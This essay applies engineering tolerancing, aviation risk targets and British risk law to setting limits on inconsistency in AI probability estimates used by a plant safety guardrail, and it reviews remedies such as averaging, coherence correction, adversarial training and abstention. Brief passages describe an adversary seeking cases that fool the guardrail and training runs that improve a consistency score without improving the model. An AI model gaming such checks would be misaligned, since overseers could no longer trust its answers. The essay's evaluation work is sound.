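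OIML's methods apply to an item with a single measurable property that has an essentially unique true value, such as the length of a steel part. A model's inconsistency has no such value because it depends on which questions the tester asks and how. The operator can get closer to this condition by fixing the questions and how the tester asks them, but the result then applies only to similar use. The mix of cases matters for both resistors and the AI's probabilities. If the factory's machine began to produce more resistors close to the limits, a larger share of those sold would be bad, even with the same meter and guard band. Similarly, the plant's losses depend on how many proposed changes have a probability of harm close to 1%.

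Engineers can often ignore the worst case because nobody in a factory gains from picking out the ten longest parts and fitting them into one machine. A guardrail's operator has to plan for the worst case on any question an adversary can influence, because the adversary may bring it about deliberately.

A further problem is that a supplier can replace an AI model overnight, while a machine part stays much the same after inspection, apart from wear. The Patriot failure shows that even an improvement can do harm if it reaches only some of the places that need it. Suppose a guardrail checks how much a change to a plant would add to the probability of harm by comparing a new estimate with a stored one for the plant as it is. The correct probabilities are 0.5% before the change and 0.6% after it. The old model understates both by 0.3 percentage points, giving 0.2% and 0.3%, so the difference of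 0.1 points is right. If the supplier corrects the model but the operator keeps the stored estimate, the guardrail compares 0.6% with 0.2%, and the change appears to add 0.4 points. The old and new models could each pass a consistency test, because the inconsistency exists only between them. After an update, the operator has to recalculate the stored estimates or test them together with the new model.

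The analogy is weakest for judging whether the probabilities are correct. In numerical computing, the data and the function determine the correct result, so a small backward error and a moderate condition number show that the computed answer is close to it. The coherent probabilities nearest to an AI's own need not be close to the correct ones. If a model is coherent but badly wrong, its distance from coherence is zero, so multiplying that distance by a condition number gives an error estimate of zero.

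Measurement has a similar weakness, since repeated readings from a badly adjusted meter can agree perfectly and all be wrong. OIML assumes that laboratories have already corrected for every significant systematic error they know of. Laboratories can look for such errors by measuring an object whose value they know, but an AI operator has few such reference cases for rare harms.

These differences mean that the engineering formulas cannot guarantee that an AI's decisions will be good, but the engineers' approach still applies. They start with what the finished product has to do and work back to the error each part may have. They choose between a worst-case and a statistical total depending on what they know about how the errors combine, and they use a guard band to allow for uncertainty in the test itself. Mimbs, at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, writes that a decision rule should ensure data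 good enough for the decision, "no more, no less". For an AI system, this is a reason not to set one strict limit for every question, since precision matters mainly near the decision threshold.

### Tolerances that engineers set by convention

Many engineering tolerances have little derivation behind them. Engineers often multiply the root-sum-square result by a fixed factor to make it less optimistic, and Scholz finds little explicit justification in the literature for some of these factors. Bender suggested 1.5 in 1962, mainly because production staff asked what limits they can hold usually name about two thirds of the true spread. For the row of ten parts, this raises the total from 0.32 mm to 0.47 mm. Another engineer introduced the formula behind a factor of 1.6 with the words "Without going deeply into a mathematical analysis". Scholz reports that critics compare such factors to a Band-Aid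 when engineers use them for shifted averages, because they do not address the shift. Bender knew that the statistical method had limits, and *Statistical Tolerancing as it Relates to Quality Control and the Designer* (Bender, 1968) compares it and the worst-case method with a third whose tolerances fall between the two.

Other conventions began with a calculation that people later stopped repeating. Calibration laboratories have long required the standard used to test an instrument to be four times as accurate as the instrument. According to *NCSLI 2024 Decision Rules* (2024), a set of conference slides, the US Navy adopted this ratio in 1955 to keep the consumer's risk at 1%. Calculating the risk for each product with slide rules was very laborious, so the Navy chose one ratio for all of them. The ratio implies a 1% risk only if manufacturers' accuracy figures hold with 95% confidence.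 According to OIML, ratios like this are also sometimes ambiguous or incompletely defined.

Designers also copy tolerances from earlier drawings. In Quality Magazine's *Control tolerances before they control you*, a quality manager at a manufacturing software company says that often nobody knows why a part has a particular tolerance.

A conventional limit for AI inconsistency, such as the cut-off that Paleka and colleagues chose for their consistency checks, would therefore not be unusual in engineering. But a factory soon discovers a bad convention because the parts do not fit. Engineers came to question root-sum-square partly because more assemblies failed than predicted. A guardrail with too loose a tolerance, however, could run for years before an accident revealed the problem. An operator who adopts a conventional limit anyway should record the losses, thresholds and mix of cases it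 assumes, so that someone can recalculate the limit when these change.

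## Working from a system's risk target to a number

An operator who wants to derive a limit for inconsistency, instead of adopting a conventional one, has to start with how much harm the whole system is allowed to cause. Safety engineers have long set such targets for aircraft and factories, but turning one into a requirement for a single component is harder, especially when that component is an AI model.

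### Targets based on severity

Civil aviation has unusually explicit risk targets. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts failures by their effects and sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for each class.

| Severity | Typical effects | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 10⁻³ |
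| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

Manufacturers do not have to prove that they meet the figure for minor failures. For catastrophic failures, they must meet the figure and also ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

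The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at one per million flight hours and estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them, which gave 10⁻⁷. They assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the total equally, which gave 10⁻⁹ for each. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gets the same result from the life of a fleet. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. With 100 possible catastrophic failures at 10⁻⁹ each, about one would happen in that time. Rushby notes that production runs now reach the thousands and that aircraft fly much more. The FAA has kept the number because safety in service has remained acceptable.

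### Who decides what is tolerable

Measurement cannot show that such a target is the right one. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive's policy document *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets guidelines for a person's yearly risk of death. A risk above 1 in 1,000 is normally unacceptable for workers, whatever the benefits. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public when someone else imposes the risk on them. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for everyone. Between these limits, a company has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

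HSE writes that the boundaries reflect the value preferences of the people concerned as well as what is practicable. One of them rests on a political decision by ministers, who judged the risk from industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames to be just tolerable after improvements. HSE used that case to set its rule that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major site should be no more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE's guidance on nuclear power originated in a recommendation by Sir Frank Layfield, who led a public inquiry into a new power station and said that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk".

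The ALARP rule comes from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. As HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains, a company must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Spending £1 million to spare five people bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 would not. The company makes this judgement first, and inspectors check it, usually by comparing the company's measures with established good practice. A new technology may have no established practice, and inspectors then have to weigh the risk directly against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it.

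At the industrial plant, meeting a derived limit may therefore not be enough. Suppose averaging the guardrail's answers over more wordings would cost 30 units a year and prevent injuries valued at 20 units. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the measure, but the operator might still have to adopt it because the cost is not grossly more than the benefit.

A limit on expected loss also does not cap the risk to any one person. If the guardrail let through ten harmful changes a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a particular worker, that worker's risk would be 1 in 100 a year, ten times HSE's limit. The plant therefore needs a separate check on individual risk.

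### Why software has traditionally had no such targets

Engineers assign failure probabilities to hardware, which wears out and breaks at rates they can estimate. As Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a software fault is there from the start, and the program fails whenever an input triggers it. Because inputs arrive unpredictably, engineers can still speak of a failure rate, but a very low rate is almost impossible to demonstrate. If a system has a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing on a ten-hour mission, testers would wait an average of about 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, for one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

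Removing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend in one experimental program and found that the program would reach the target after 23 faults were removed, but that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that the reliability anyone can scientifically justify claiming is "relatively modest".

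Aviation authorities have therefore regulated how developers write and check software. Under the DO-178B standard, software whose failure could be catastrophic had to meet 66 objectives for documents, reviews and tests, while software with only minor effects had to meet 28. Rushby calls the link between these objectives and the permitted failure rates a conundrum, because the objectives all concern correctness and it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean a particular failure rate. One proposed answer is that more evidence raises the probability that the software contains no dangerous fault.

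That answer does not suit a trained neural network, which its developers expect to be wrong on some inputs. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, expects aviation regulators to require numerical targets for such components. Pai defines a network's failure probability as the share of inputs it gets wrong, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in use.

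The plant guardrail is easier to test than a flight control system because it makes only about 27 decisions a day and its target is far less strict than one failure in a billion. Butler and Finelli's estimate of a million years of testing is for a system that handles ten inputs a second. They calculate that testing a system that handles one input a day would take 1.3 years if testers could run ten inputs a second. The main obstacle to testing the guardrail is still the shortage of rare-harm cases with known answers.

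### From missed warnings to a miss rate per image

Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. A neural network looks for the sign in images from a forward-facing camera. Other software then confirms the sign if enough of the twelve images in a sequence contain it. The sequence has to be short because, at 30 knots, a pilot who takes 3 seconds to react and then brakes at the maximum rate needs about 66 metres to stop. If the system must detect a sign from 85 metres away, it has about 1.2 seconds to do so.

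Pilots are supposed to watch for these signs themselves, so a missed warning is a minor failure with a target of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The safety assessment uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes, and gives missed signs a share of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. It assumes two signs per flight, so it halves that share to 2 × 10⁻⁴ for each taxi operation.

Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If the software requires six detections, it fails when at least seven of the twelve images are misses. For independent images, the probability of this is

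P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. The result is 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is 0.124. Pai sets a stricter requirement of 0.1, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target.

The choice of formula affects the answer. An earlier analysis of the same system used an approximation and accepted five detections and a miss rate of up to 0.19. By the formula above, the system would miss 4 × 10⁻⁴ of signs at those values, twice Pai's target.

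Pai then calculates how many images a test needs. Suppose testers want at most a probability α that the miss rate they measure differs from the true one by more than m. A general result called Hoeffding's inequality guarantees this if the number of independent images is at least

ln(2/α) / (2m²).

Pai sets α to 0.001 and m to 0.012, half the difference between 0.124 and 0.1. With these values, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size of 26,393 images, and halving m would quadruple it. Because the inequality holds for any distribution, it usually gives a larger sample than necessary.

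### Whether the images are independent

The twelve images in a sequence are not independent, because they show the same sign in the same light a fraction of a second apart. Pai acknowledges this but defends the calculation on the grounds that random misses are a middle case between a network that always detects the sign and one that never does, and that the formula only sets the requirements. Testers have to verify those requirements on realistic sequences, without assuming independence again.

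This defence is weaker for the per-image requirement than for the target itself. Suppose a network misses every image of 10% of signs, perhaps because they are dirty, and detects every image of the others. Its miss rate per image is 0.1, as Pai requires, but it misses 10% of signs, which is 500 times the target. The system also exceeds the target in a much milder case. If the miss rate is 60% in fog, and 0.5% of approaches are in fog, it misses about 0.3% of signs, which is 17 times the target, although fog adds only 0.003 to the average miss rate.

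Testers would find such problems by checking the target directly on whole sequences, as Pai recommends. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of signs, they would need about 15,000 independent approaches with no missed signs. The 26,393 images in Pai's calculation must also be independent, so twelve images of one approach do not count as twelve independent images.

FAA guidance treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. By that standard, twelve misses of the same sign would count as one. The same caution applies to ten levels of answers from one language model.

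Pai also leaves out false alarms and accepts that this makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be. Pai assumes that the camera works properly and that nothing in view resembles a No Entry sign.

### A limit for the plant guardrail

Pai's method can be adapted to inconsistency by passing a limit down from the decision to each level of sub-questions. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, describe a general way to do this, based on their work with a self-navigating ferry. Each part of the ferry has a contract to guarantee something if certain assumptions hold. For example, the control system guarantees a safe distance from obstacles, assuming that another component reports where they are. McGeorge and Glomsrud avoid the fixed classes that many industries use to decide how strictly to check a component, because they think technology now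 changes too fast for past experience to justify them.

In the guardrail, each level of sub-questions can also have a contract. The contract guarantees that the level's answers differ by no more than a fixed amount from what the answers below it imply, assuming those answers are right. The table shows how to derive that amount from the loss the operator will accept.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
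|---|---|---|
| Loss that inconsistency may cause in one decision | Chosen by the operator | 0.1 units |
| Error allowed in the final probability | 0.1 / 100 | 0.001 |
| Inconsistency allowed at each level | 0.001 / 10 | 0.0001 |
| Highest measured value that passes the test | 0.0001 − 0.00002 | 0.00008 |

The division by 100 comes from the regret bound, and the division by ten allows for inconsistencies that add up across levels. The last step subtracts a guard band of two standard uncertainties, each 0.00001, which leaves 0.00008, or 0.008 percentage points.

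An allowance of 0.1 units is a tenth of the loss from needlessly blocking one change. If all 10,000 decisions in a year lost that much, the total would be 1,000 units, about the loss from ten harmful changes. With the mix of changes described earlier, though, an error of 0.001 in every estimate would cause a loss of only about 2 units a year.

The limit for each level applies to an average over circumstances, weighted by their probabilities, so a fairly large inconsistency can be acceptable if it concerns an unlikely circumstance. Suppose the model gives a stuck valve a probability of 0.5%, and its probability of harm with a stuck valve differs by 1 percentage point from what the level below implies. This shifts the final estimate by 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005, which is half the level's limit.

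Even so, measuring to this precision is difficult. Rounding to four decimal places can introduce an error of 0.00005, which is more than half the limit, so the model would have to give at least five. Random variation is a bigger obstacle. If repeated answers to one question have a standard deviation of 0.001, a tester needs 10,000 repetitions to reduce the standard uncertainty of their average to 0.00001. The operator also has to check individual cases, because a model with an average inconsistency of 0.00008 could exceed the limit in many of them.

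### How far current models are from the limit

The two most consistent models in Potash's tests, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had average gaps of 0.015 and 0.019 between a direct answer and the answer calculated from its parts. These are about 190 and 240 times the test limit of 0.00008.

This comparison is rough because Potash tested only probabilities between 10% and 90%. If the gaps stay constant in log-odds instead of percentage points, they would be about 0.0008 and 0.0013 for an estimate of 1%, which is 10 and 16 times the limit.

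If inconsistencies at different levels were independent, the root-sum-square rule would allow about 0.0003 per level instead of 0.0001. Even 0.0003 is well below the gaps on either scale, and the operator would have to show that the inconsistencies are independent.

### Redesigning the system to loosen the limit

The operator can make the system tolerate more inconsistency, for example by referring doubtful cases to a person. Suppose the guardrail allows a change if its estimate is below 0.2%, blocks it if the estimate is above 5%, and refers everything in between.

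An estimate that leads to automatic approval is then at least 0.8 percentage points below the threshold of 1%. Inconsistency can reverse the decision only if it shifts the estimate by more than that. With ten levels, each can therefore be inconsistent by up to 0.008/10 = 0.0008 without making an automatic decision wrong, provided that the lowest-level answers are right. This is eight times the original limit. In general, if a is the highest estimate that leads to automatic approval and n is the number of levels, the limit for each level is

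(p* − a) / n.

Lowering `a` loosens the limit, but the limit can never exceed `p*/n`, which is 0.001 here. If current gaps of 0.015 hold at low probabilities, referral alone cannot bring the system within the limit.

The upper end of the range could be lower than 5%. Automatic blocking is safe from an inconsistency of 0.8 points at any estimate above 1.8%, so referring changes with estimates between 1.8% and 5% does not affect the limit. Those referrals are worthwhile only if reviewers often clear the changes as harmless.

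Suppose 1,500 of the 10,000 yearly changes have estimates between 0.2% and 5%, and each referral takes reviewers time worth 0.1 units, or 150 units a year in total. Without the reviews, if every estimate understated the probability of harm by 0.8 points, the loss would be about 128 units with the earlier mix of changes. On average, the time spent on reviews would be worth slightly more than the loss they prevented, unless reviewers also caught other errors. The reviews may still be justified because, without them, a single decision could lose 0.8 units, eight times what the operator allows.

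Reviewers make mistakes too, and the FAA does not currently consider it feasible to estimate the probability of flight crew errors. Its guidance lets a manufacturer rely on the crew if they will recognise the problem and can respond in time without an excessive workload. A plant that refers too many changes may give its reviewers an excessive workload, so the range has to be narrow enough for them to examine each case properly.

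Using fewer levels also loosens the limit on each one. With five levels instead of ten, each would be allowed twice as much inconsistency. However, each question would have to cover more, and the model might answer it less consistently. Switching to five levels helps only if the inconsistency per level stays below twice what it was with ten.

Limiting the possible loss can have a larger effect. The operator could let the guardrail approve only small changes to the settings, or add an independent shutdown system that stops most accidents before they become serious. Suppose this limits the loss from a harmful change to 9 units. The threshold rises to 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and the regret bound becomes 10ε. An allowance of 0.1 units then permits an error of 0.01, or 0.001 per level. Similarly, Pai's target is fairly loose because the pilot is a separate safeguard. But if the shutdown system used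 the same faulty sensor as the guardrail, both could fail together and the loss could exceed 9 units.

The table compares these designs before a guard band is subtracted. Without referral, inconsistency can add up to 0.1 units of loss per decision, whereas referral prevents it from making an automatic decision wrong.

| Design | Limit per level |
|---|---|
| Ten levels, no referral | 0.0001 |
| Five levels, no referral | 0.0002 |
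| Ten levels, estimates from 0.2% to 5% referred | 0.0008 |
| Ten levels, no referral, harm capped at 9 units | 0.001 |
| Five levels, estimates from 0.2% to 5% referred | 0.0016 |
| Five levels, estimates from 2% to 18% referred, harm capped at 9 units | 0.016 |

Only the last design has a limit close to the gaps in current models. GPT-6.1 Sol's average gap of 0.015 is just below the limit, and Claude Opus 5.5's 0.019 is above it. The comparison is also less speculative for this design, because its 10% threshold is at the edge of the range Potash tested. But these are averages, so either model could exceed the limit on individual questions. Averaging over wordings might reduce the gaps further.

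### Measured inputs and value judgements

The calculation mixes facts about the plant with decisions about what is acceptable. The table separates them for the original design.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from blocking a harmless change | 1 unit | Measured from production and staff costs |
| Loss from allowing a harmful change | 99 units | Partly measured (damage, lost production) and partly a value judgement (injuries) |
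| Loss allowed per decision | 0.1 units | Value judgement |
| Number of levels | 10 | Design choice |
| How inconsistencies combine | They add up in full | Cautious assumption that measurements could replace |
| Standard uncertainty of the test | 0.00001 | Measured |
| Size of the guard band | Two standard uncertainties | Value judgement about the risk of approving an unsuitable model |

Some of the value judgements affect the result more than better measurement would. If the operator counted a harmful change as 199 units instead of 99, the limit per level would fall from 0.0001 to 0.00005, and the test limit from 0.00008 to 0.00003. Halving the measurement uncertainty would raise the test limit only from 0.00008 to 0.00009. Engineers can do the arithmetic and design the test, but the plant's management and regulator need to agree to the value placed on an injury and the loss allowed per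 decision. The workers who bear the risk should have a say in both.

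## Bringing a system within the limit and checking it in use

The plant guardrail needs answers consistent to about 0.01 percentage points at each level, and current models' inconsistency is at least ten times that. The operator can loosen the limit by redesigning the guardrail, and can also try to make the answers more consistent. Waiting for larger models may not be enough, because some of the inconsistency can come from what the training rewards.

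### Why more data and larger models may not be enough

In Dragonevskiy's example of two authors, described earlier, a model answers according to the style of the question. Suppose the authors are engineers who disagree about whether a valve is safe at 200 °C. The one who calls it safe wrote 80% of the formal reports in the training text, and the other wrote 80% of the informal emails. The model will put "safe" at 80% when a question reads like a report and 20% when it reads like an email.

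A model that answered 50% in both styles would be consistent, but it would get a worse training score. The usual score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the answer that appeared in the text, and lower is better. Answers of 80% and 20% score 0.50, while answering 50% every time scores 0.69. More text lets the model estimate the 80% and the 20% more precisely but doesn't bring them closer together. A bettor who sells a bet that pays one unit if the valve is safe for 0.8 units, and buys the same bet for 0.2, gains 0.6 units whether or not the valve is safe.

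The style of a text is evidence about who wrote it, so one can object that the model is reasoning correctly. Dragonevskiy accepts this, but replies that people who question a working system choose their own style, and that choice is not evidence about the valve. However, it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree, so *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends giving the model a fixed role and testing it within that role.

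Changing the training data might also help. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording most text as a claim by a particular source. The data would then contain "this engineer wrote in a report that the valve is safe", and the model would assess the valve's safety as a separate hypothesis. This is the plan for Scientist AI, the predictor that prompted Potash's tests. Operators cannot use this approach yet, because the paper gives requirements for recording text this way but no finished method, and its plan does not start from an existing language model.

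Dragonevskiy's measurements are compatible with the two-author explanation. The amount a bettor could gain when the question format changed did not fall steadily as models got larger. It was 0.021 per unit staked for a model with 3 billion parameters, a third of the amount for the model with 7 billion. But Dragonevskiy noticed this pattern after seeing the results, and the models had further training after learning to predict text, so the measurements do not test the explanation.

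### Averaging repeated answers

Averaging over nine wordings should divide wording noise by three, but it leaves persistent inconsistency unchanged. With Potash's estimates, GLM 5.3's typical inconsistency would fall from 0.54 to 0.21 in log-odds, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's would fall only from 0.57 to 0.33. The wordings also have to differ in ways that affect the answer. In the two-author example, nine formal wordings would all give 80%, so their average would also be 80%.

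*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared averaging with other remedies on 1,587 questions about future events. For each question, a model wrote related ones, including its negation and, for some, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. GPT-5.1 then searched the web and answered every question separately. The table shows how each remedy changed the results, and a negative figure is an improvement in every column. The two right-hand columns are based on the squared difference between the total of the answers and 100%.

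| Remedy | Brier score | Negation pairs | Sets of alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −76% | −21% |
| Nearest coherent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 revises the related answers together | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Small model trained to reconcile the answers | −9.3% | −89% | −90% |
| The same, without seeing GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −85% | −87% |

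Averaging ten runs should reduce the part of the squared error that comes from chance to a tenth. If so, chance caused about 85% of the squared error on negation pairs but only about a quarter on sets of alternatives. An operator who tested only negations would conclude that averaging nearly solves the problem. For a model like GPT-OSS-120B, which almost always repeats its answer exactly, averaging helps little on any question.

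### Asking related questions together

A model that sees related questions in one query can make its answers fit together, which removes persistent inconsistency as well as noise. This worked almost perfectly for Andrews and Sarkar's fourteen stock questions. When they asked questions two at a time, pairing an event with its negation made the full set of answers more consistent than asking each question alone, but pairing loosely related events made it less consistent.

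Making probabilities consistent this way can reduce their accuracy. In the third row of the table, GPT-5.1 received the related questions, its earlier answers and the rules those answers had to satisfy. It removed every contradiction, but its forecasts became less accurate. When Yuan and colleagues also showed it the reasoning behind the earlier answers and asked for new probabilities one at a time, accuracy improved by 5.8%, but its errors on negations and sets of alternatives fell by only about a fifth.

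Probabilities that agree within one query can also conflict with those from the next, and the plant guardrail may not be able to get all its probabilities from a single query. If each of its ten levels splits every case in two, the lowest level has 1,024 cases.

### Correcting the answers afterwards

Software can replace the answers with the nearest coherent set, which removes both kinds of inconsistency from the answers to the listed questions. The correction does not identify which answer was wrong, so it can make a correct answer wrong, as in the earlier coin example.

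The correction is certain to improve the Brier score for the whole set, but not the accuracy of individual verdicts. When Dragonevskiy applied it to a small model's answers about real facts, the share of answers on the right side of 50% rose from 52.7% to 61.2% for pairs of a statement and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% for pairs of paraphrases. Suppose a model gives a true statement 60% in one wording and 30% in another. The correction changes both to 45%, which reduces the total squared error from 0.65 to 0.61 but moves the first answer to the wrong side of 50%.

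Choosing between conflicting answers requires more information than the probabilities themselves. Yuan and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read the related questions together with GPT-5.1's answers and reasoning, and to give new probabilities. The training rewarded accuracy, consistency and closeness to the original answers about equally. Most of the gain in accuracy came from including the reasoning, as the last two rows of the table show. The new probabilities were clearly more consistent than the average of ten runs, but their better Brier score could be due to chance.

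Even after this correction, the answers are much too inconsistent for the plant. Totals for negation pairs typically differed from 100% by about 7 percentage points, down from 22, and totals for sets of alternatives by about 15, down from 47.

### Averaging over explicit explanations

Another remedy in Scientist AI's design uses a component called the Explainer, which proposes statements that bear on the question, such as "the relief valve is stuck". The Predictor gives the probability of each statement and the probability of harm if it is true, and the system averages over the statements by the law of total probability. Bengio and colleagues expect this to make answers more coherent than quick direct ones. People can also inspect the recorded explanations.

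The average's accuracy still depends on the accuracy of its parts, though. In Potash's tests of ordinary models, the answer calculated from parts was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. Calculating from parts reduced the average error for three of the seven models, by at most 0.07 in log-odds. Potash concludes that a system built this way from current models would inherit their persistent errors. Scientist AI's Predictor would be specially trained to prevent such errors, so these results do not show how well it would do.

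Sampling the explanations also adds noise, which matters for rare harms. If the Explainer drew 20 explanations in proportion to their probability, it would miss a cause with a probability of 1% about 82% of the time. If that cause accounted for most of the danger, the estimate would usually be too low. An Explainer for the plant would have to oversample dangerous causes and correct for this when averaging.

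### Training against an adversary

The remedies described so far leave the original model unchanged. Dragonevskiy instead trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters against a bettor that looks for contradictions. The bettor compared the model's answers to a statement and its negation, and its answers to the same statement in two question formats. Training penalised the model by the amount the bettor could gain, and also taught it to answer factual questions. In a second experiment, Dragonevskiy added a calibration term, which penalises the squared error on statements whose truth is known.

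| Result on new questions | Before training | Facts only (10 runs) | Facts and bettor (4 runs) | Facts, bettor and calibration (10 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median inconsistency on negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| Average gain from changing format | 0.10 | 0.116 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on facts | 55% | 83% | 79% | 85% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 72% | 94% | 70% | 91% |

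The hundredfold fall in inconsistency on negations, mentioned earlier, had a drawback. Without the calibration term, two of the four runs did no better than guessing on chains of comparisons, such as deciding whether A is higher than C given that A is higher than B and B is higher than C. Dragonevskiy found two ways training could fail and still leave the bettor no inconsistency to exploit. A model could answer 50% to everything, or it could give extreme answers that agreed with one another but had no connection to the truth.

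With the calibration term, only one run in ten clearly deteriorated. The weaker penalty in the second experiment does not explain the improvement, because four more runs at the original strength also stayed accurate. Dragonevskiy had also begun keeping the best version from each run, which may have helped.

A later experiment separated the effects of the two terms. Calibration alone cut the median inconsistency on negations from 0.282 to 0.118, so it accounts for some of the improvement there. Inconsistency between formats fell only when the bettor was included. Adversarial training is therefore the most direct of these remedies for the two-author problem, because the bettor, unlike ordinary training, compares answers across contexts. It is not yet reliable in larger models. At 7 billion parameters, one run in four collapsed on the facts, although a few further runs with adjusted settings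 all succeeded.

### How a good score can defeat its purpose

The collapsed runs show how a developer who optimises a measure of inconsistency can improve the score without improving the model. Qwen2.5-7B's good score is also doubtful. Before any training against the bettor, this 7-billion-parameter model had near-zero inconsistency and near-total confidence. Even among its less confident answers, few were between 5% and 95%, although some questions concerned invented people and places, for which the honest answer was often near 50%.

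Large models do not have to behave this way, and size may not be the cause. SmolLM3-3B, from a different developer, was much more confident about real subjects than about invented ones. An operator can check a system with the same comparison by including questions that nobody could answer from the information given. If the model is nearly certain about those, its consistency comes from overconfidence.

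However, making answers more extreme does not always improve the score, because extreme answers look consistent only if they already favour the same outcome. When Yuan and colleagues used a fixed formula to push GPT-5.1's forecasts towards 0% and 100%, the squared error on negation pairs rose by 61%, because the formula also enlarged disagreements near 50%.

The choice of test questions and of summary figure can also make a model look more consistent than it is. Dragonevskiy trained Phi-3.5, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, against the bettor using one way of phrasing negation. Its median inconsistency was below 0.00001 on that phrasing and 0.0052 on a new one. The second figure is still about 24 times lower than without the bettor, but a tester who reused the training phrasing would have understated the model's inconsistency several hundredfold. Even on the training phrasing, the average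 was 0.076, so some pairs still contradicted each other badly. Test questions for the plant guardrail therefore need to be kept from its developer, and the tolerance should apply to an average or a high percentile, alongside the separate limit on error.

### Abstaining when answers disagree

Since no remedy removes all inconsistency, a system can also check each decision as it arises and abstain when the answers disagree too much. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, built such a check for a system that plans the response to a cyberattack. At each step a language model proposes three actions and predicts how much longer the recovery would take after each. If T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the predictions and T̄ is their average, the consistency is

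λ = exp(−0.9 × average of (Tᵢ − T̄)²).

Identical predictions give a consistency, λ, of 1. If λ is above a threshold, the system takes the action with the shortest predicted recovery. Otherwise it abstains, gets feedback by testing the action on a simulated copy of the network or asking an expert, and tries again. Hammar and colleagues set the threshold at 0.9, which is strict. Predictions of 5, 5 and 6 remaining steps give 0.82, so if the model predicts in whole steps, only complete agreement passes.

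They chose this value from 100 cases in which they knew that the system's preferred action was useless or harmful, which they call a hallucination. To let through at most a share κ of such cases, the method sorts the n known cases by consistency and sets the threshold at the one in position

(n + 1)(1 − κ), rounded up.

For n = 100 known bad cases and κ = 0.05, the threshold is the 96th value in order. If a new bad case comes from the same source as the known ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 101 positions in the combined order. Five of these are above the threshold, so the probability that the bad action gets through is 5/101, just under 5%. The proof works for any measure of consistency, so an operator could use the gap between probabilities instead.

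Even when the guarantee holds, more than 5% of accepted actions can be bad. Suppose a fifth of the system's preferred actions are bad. If the check accepts 80% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones, 1.5% of accepted actions are bad. But if it also accepts only 5% of the good ones, a fifth of accepted actions are bad, the same share as without the check. In tests on 25 incidents, the average hallucination rate was 2% with abstention and 6% without it. The system asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests were unnecessary.

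Applying this method to the plant would require a record of harmful changes that the guardrail would have allowed. A 5% guarantee requires at least 19 of them and a 1% guarantee at least 99. With fewer, the system abstains every time. A plant with a good safety record may not have 19. Simulated accidents could make up the shortfall, but the guarantee would then hold only if real accidents resembled them. The guarantee would also fail against an adversary who looks for harmful changes on which the guardrail's answers agree.

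A simpler rule needs no such record. The guardrail could query the AI about each change in several wordings and refer the change to a person whenever some of the probabilities are below 1% and others are above it. Disagreements that do not affect the decision would not trigger a referral.

Abstaining can itself be dangerous. If pressure is rising and an operator asks to open a valve, blocking the request while waiting for a reviewer could cause an accident. Bengio and colleagues' design allows for this by withholding an answer only if the predicted log-odds of harm from releasing it exceed those from withholding it by more than a set amount.

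### Stable answers that are wrong

Run-time consistency checks miss a mistake that a model makes every time. *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) gave three models a table of gene statistics and asked them to select genes by stated rules, ten times for each prompt. A standard statistical program provided the correct selection. When asked for the top 20 among borderline genes, each model gave the same list all ten times. Gemini 3's list matched the correct one, but GPT-5.2's overlapped with it by only 14% (genes on both lists as a percentage of genes on either), and Claude Opus 4.5's had no genes in common with it.

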